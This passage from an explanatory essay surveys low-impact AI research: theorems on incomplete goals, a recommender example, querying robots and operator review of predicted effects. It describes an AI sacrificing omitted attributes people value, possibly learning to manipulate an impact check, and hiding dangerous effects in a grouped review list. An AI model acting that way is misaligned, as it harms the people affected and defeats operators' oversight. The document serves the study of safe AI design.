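This is not always a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u to people must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any u, any incomplete goal and any attribute the goal omits, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that the AI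 will eventually drive utility down to u or below. If the condition fails, so does the guarantee for at least one incomplete goal.

The paper's example is a content recommendation system. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The AI's goal includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one way this could unfold, using invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

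| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| The AI has used the spare resources | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| The AI has traded away some diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The AI has traded away the rest | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The AI helps at first, but by the end people are worse off than when it started. If it had to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it would stop at the second row, with a utility of 19.5 out of a possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general case. The designers set the AI's goal equal to people's utility with the omitted attributes at their starting values. As long as the AI keeps those attributes there, any gain in its score is an equal gain for people.

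Low-impact agents have some theoretical support, but only if the AI can hold the right things fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe keeping an AI from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes as a fundamentally difficult problem. Tracking coarse variables is one attempt to solve it. If an attribute that people care about can fall without changing any variable in the set, the AI can still sacrifice that attribute to pursue its objective.

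The theorems assume a goal that always rewards more, but Armstrong and Levinstein's paperclip maker gains nothing from clips beyond the first thousand. It therefore has much less to gain from trading attributes away. It can still gain a little by making its success more certain, and if the resources for this come from something outside the variable set, there is no penalty to outweigh that gain.

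Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people revise the AI's goal at regular intervals. At each revision, people choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its current value. Revenue and engagement start with sensitivities of 0.25, and diversity and well-being with about 0.08, so revenue and engagement are a good goal for the AI at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its highest, so people should stop the AI.

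The method requires people to know which attributes they currently care about most, but not how to value every possible future. It also assumes that the AI never wastes resources. Without that restriction, an AI could cause an enormous loss of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone had time to intervene. In the worst case, the best people could do would be to switch it off immediately.

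### Predicting what people would object to

Designers could also let an AI learn which changes people object to. A commenter on Arbital's entry proposed an AI that avoids changing a variable if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic. Designers would then not have to define "important" or "large" for the AI.

The commenter argued that this should work at least as well as first teaching the AI to measure impact. Suppose the AI can learn what a big change is but not the more complicated idea of an important one. If 1% of big changes are important, it can give each big change a 1% chance of being important and avoid every change with at least that chance. It would then avoid all big changes, as it would under an impact penalty. As it learns more about people, it can permit the harmless ones.

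Yudkowsky replied that an AI trained on labelled examples might learn a peculiar version of "problematic" that works until the AI discovers new kinds of action. Its planning would then search for cases where the learned concept is wrong, much as people search for patterns of static that fool an image classifier. He thought that if low impact had a simple core that people understood, they could be more confident about what the AI would do in new situations. The commenter doubted that low impact had a simple core, and thought that learning had a better record than working out such concepts by hand.

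Both were concerned about the move from a weak AI with simple plans to a stronger AI with cleverer ones. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) also leaves open how well an agent can learn from human oversight to avoid side effects. It suggests that a general penalty for side effects could reduce the oversight needed. It also mentions a 2019 method that gets some information about people's values without asking anyone, by assuming that people have already arranged the world as they like it. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been taking care not to break it.

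Language models have made this kind of prediction easier to try. Naiff and Goel propose collecting people's ratings of how much impact various actions have, then using them to train a separate classifier once the AI has a model of the world. Training this classifier need not change the world model. They regard ChatGPT as a rough example because its makers trained it to refuse certain requests, which is its equivalent of doing nothing. Users found many ways around those refusals, and Naiff and Goel warn that an AI might likewise learn to manipulate a check on its impact. Pysklo and colleagues used language models for a narrower version of this task when they set the permitted changes for their software tests.

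This approach needs a lot of information about values, because the examples have to cover every kind of change the AI might make. But people can supply this information as separate judgements, without a theory that connects them.

### Asking about a few variables

An AI could ask the user about only the variables its plans would change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, study a robot that has to cross a building and turn off a switch. The robot sorts the building's features into free ones it may change, locked ones it may not, and unknown ones. To be safe, it treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

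The quickest route would dirty a carpet. On other routes, the robot would have to move a box and open a door, or open the door and walk further. The robot works out its best plan for different combinations of locked and free features, and records what each plan would change. Between them, its best plans in this building would change the carpet, two boxes and one door. None would change a third box or another door, so the robot doesn't ask about those.

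If the robot can ask about only k features, it chooses the set of k features with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much better its plan could have been if it had asked about a different set of k features, and the worst case is the set of answers that makes this regret largest.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets. It always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and took less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was greatest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

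In this first study, the robot always had at least one safe route before it asked anything. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) removes that assumption. Its robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

In one example, a robot has two routes. Both cross carpet 1, then one crosses carpet 2 and the other carpet 3. There is a 50% chance that the user will let the robot dirty carpet 1, and a 60% chance for each of the others. If the robot starts with carpet 2 because permission is more likely, it asks 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with carpet 1, it asks only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, two quick methods based on this idea needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, calculating the best strategy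 took about 41 seconds per question.

Tracking a million coarse variables is attractive because the number of questions the AI must ask people depends on how many variables the useful plans would change, not on how many it tracks. An AI that cures cancer might need to ask about a few dozen. People would answer only yes or no about each, which is very little information about their values.

The method makes the strong assumptions that the robot has a perfect model of the building and that the user understands every feature. Both studies also assume that the robot can't infer from permission to change one feature whether it may change others. With 30 relevant features, the robot might in the worst case have to calculate plans for 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. It can also ask only about features in its description of the building. If the description doesn't include the cat, the robot won't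 ask whether it may leave the door open.

### Sorting changes for people to review

The last approach puts no information about values into the measure. Yudkowsky suggests in Arbital's entry that even if a penalty proves unworkable, an AI could use an impact measure to show its operators all the large effects of a plan, sorted by size. The operators would then decide which effects were acceptable. If the measure were reliable, they would see every effect that people would consider large.

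If the operators review the AI's predicted effects before it acts, the designers don't need to list permitted effects in advance. The operators could approve a cancer cure, for example, even if its effects were enormous. But the order in which the effects were listed for review would still depend on how the designers weighted the variables. If they weighted by mass, tiny shifts in the planets' orbits would appear above the deaths of everyone on Earth.

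A badly ordered list of effects is dangerous because people have limited time to check it. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagined ten checkers who could each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, or 440 checks a day in total. If a catastrophic effect were 1,000th on the list, they would reach it on the third day at the earliest, or on the 25th day if they did only detailed checks. He expected that any procedure strong enough to catch the disasters would also produce a huge number of false alarms.

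Naiff and Goel suggest comparing impact with expected benefit, which could help operators decide which effects to review first. An AI that restrains someone because he might commit a crime has a large impact for a small and doubtful gain. Operators could start with effects like this, where the impact is high and the value is low or very uncertain. They would then need at least a rough estimate of each effect's value before reviewing it.

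Operators would also have to decide what counts as one item. If a plan to corner the steel market changed 5,000 variables and the AI listed them separately, the ten checkers would need more than eleven days to check them all. Grouping the changes under a single cause would leave one item to check, but the operators would have to make sure the AI had not put something dangerous in the same group.
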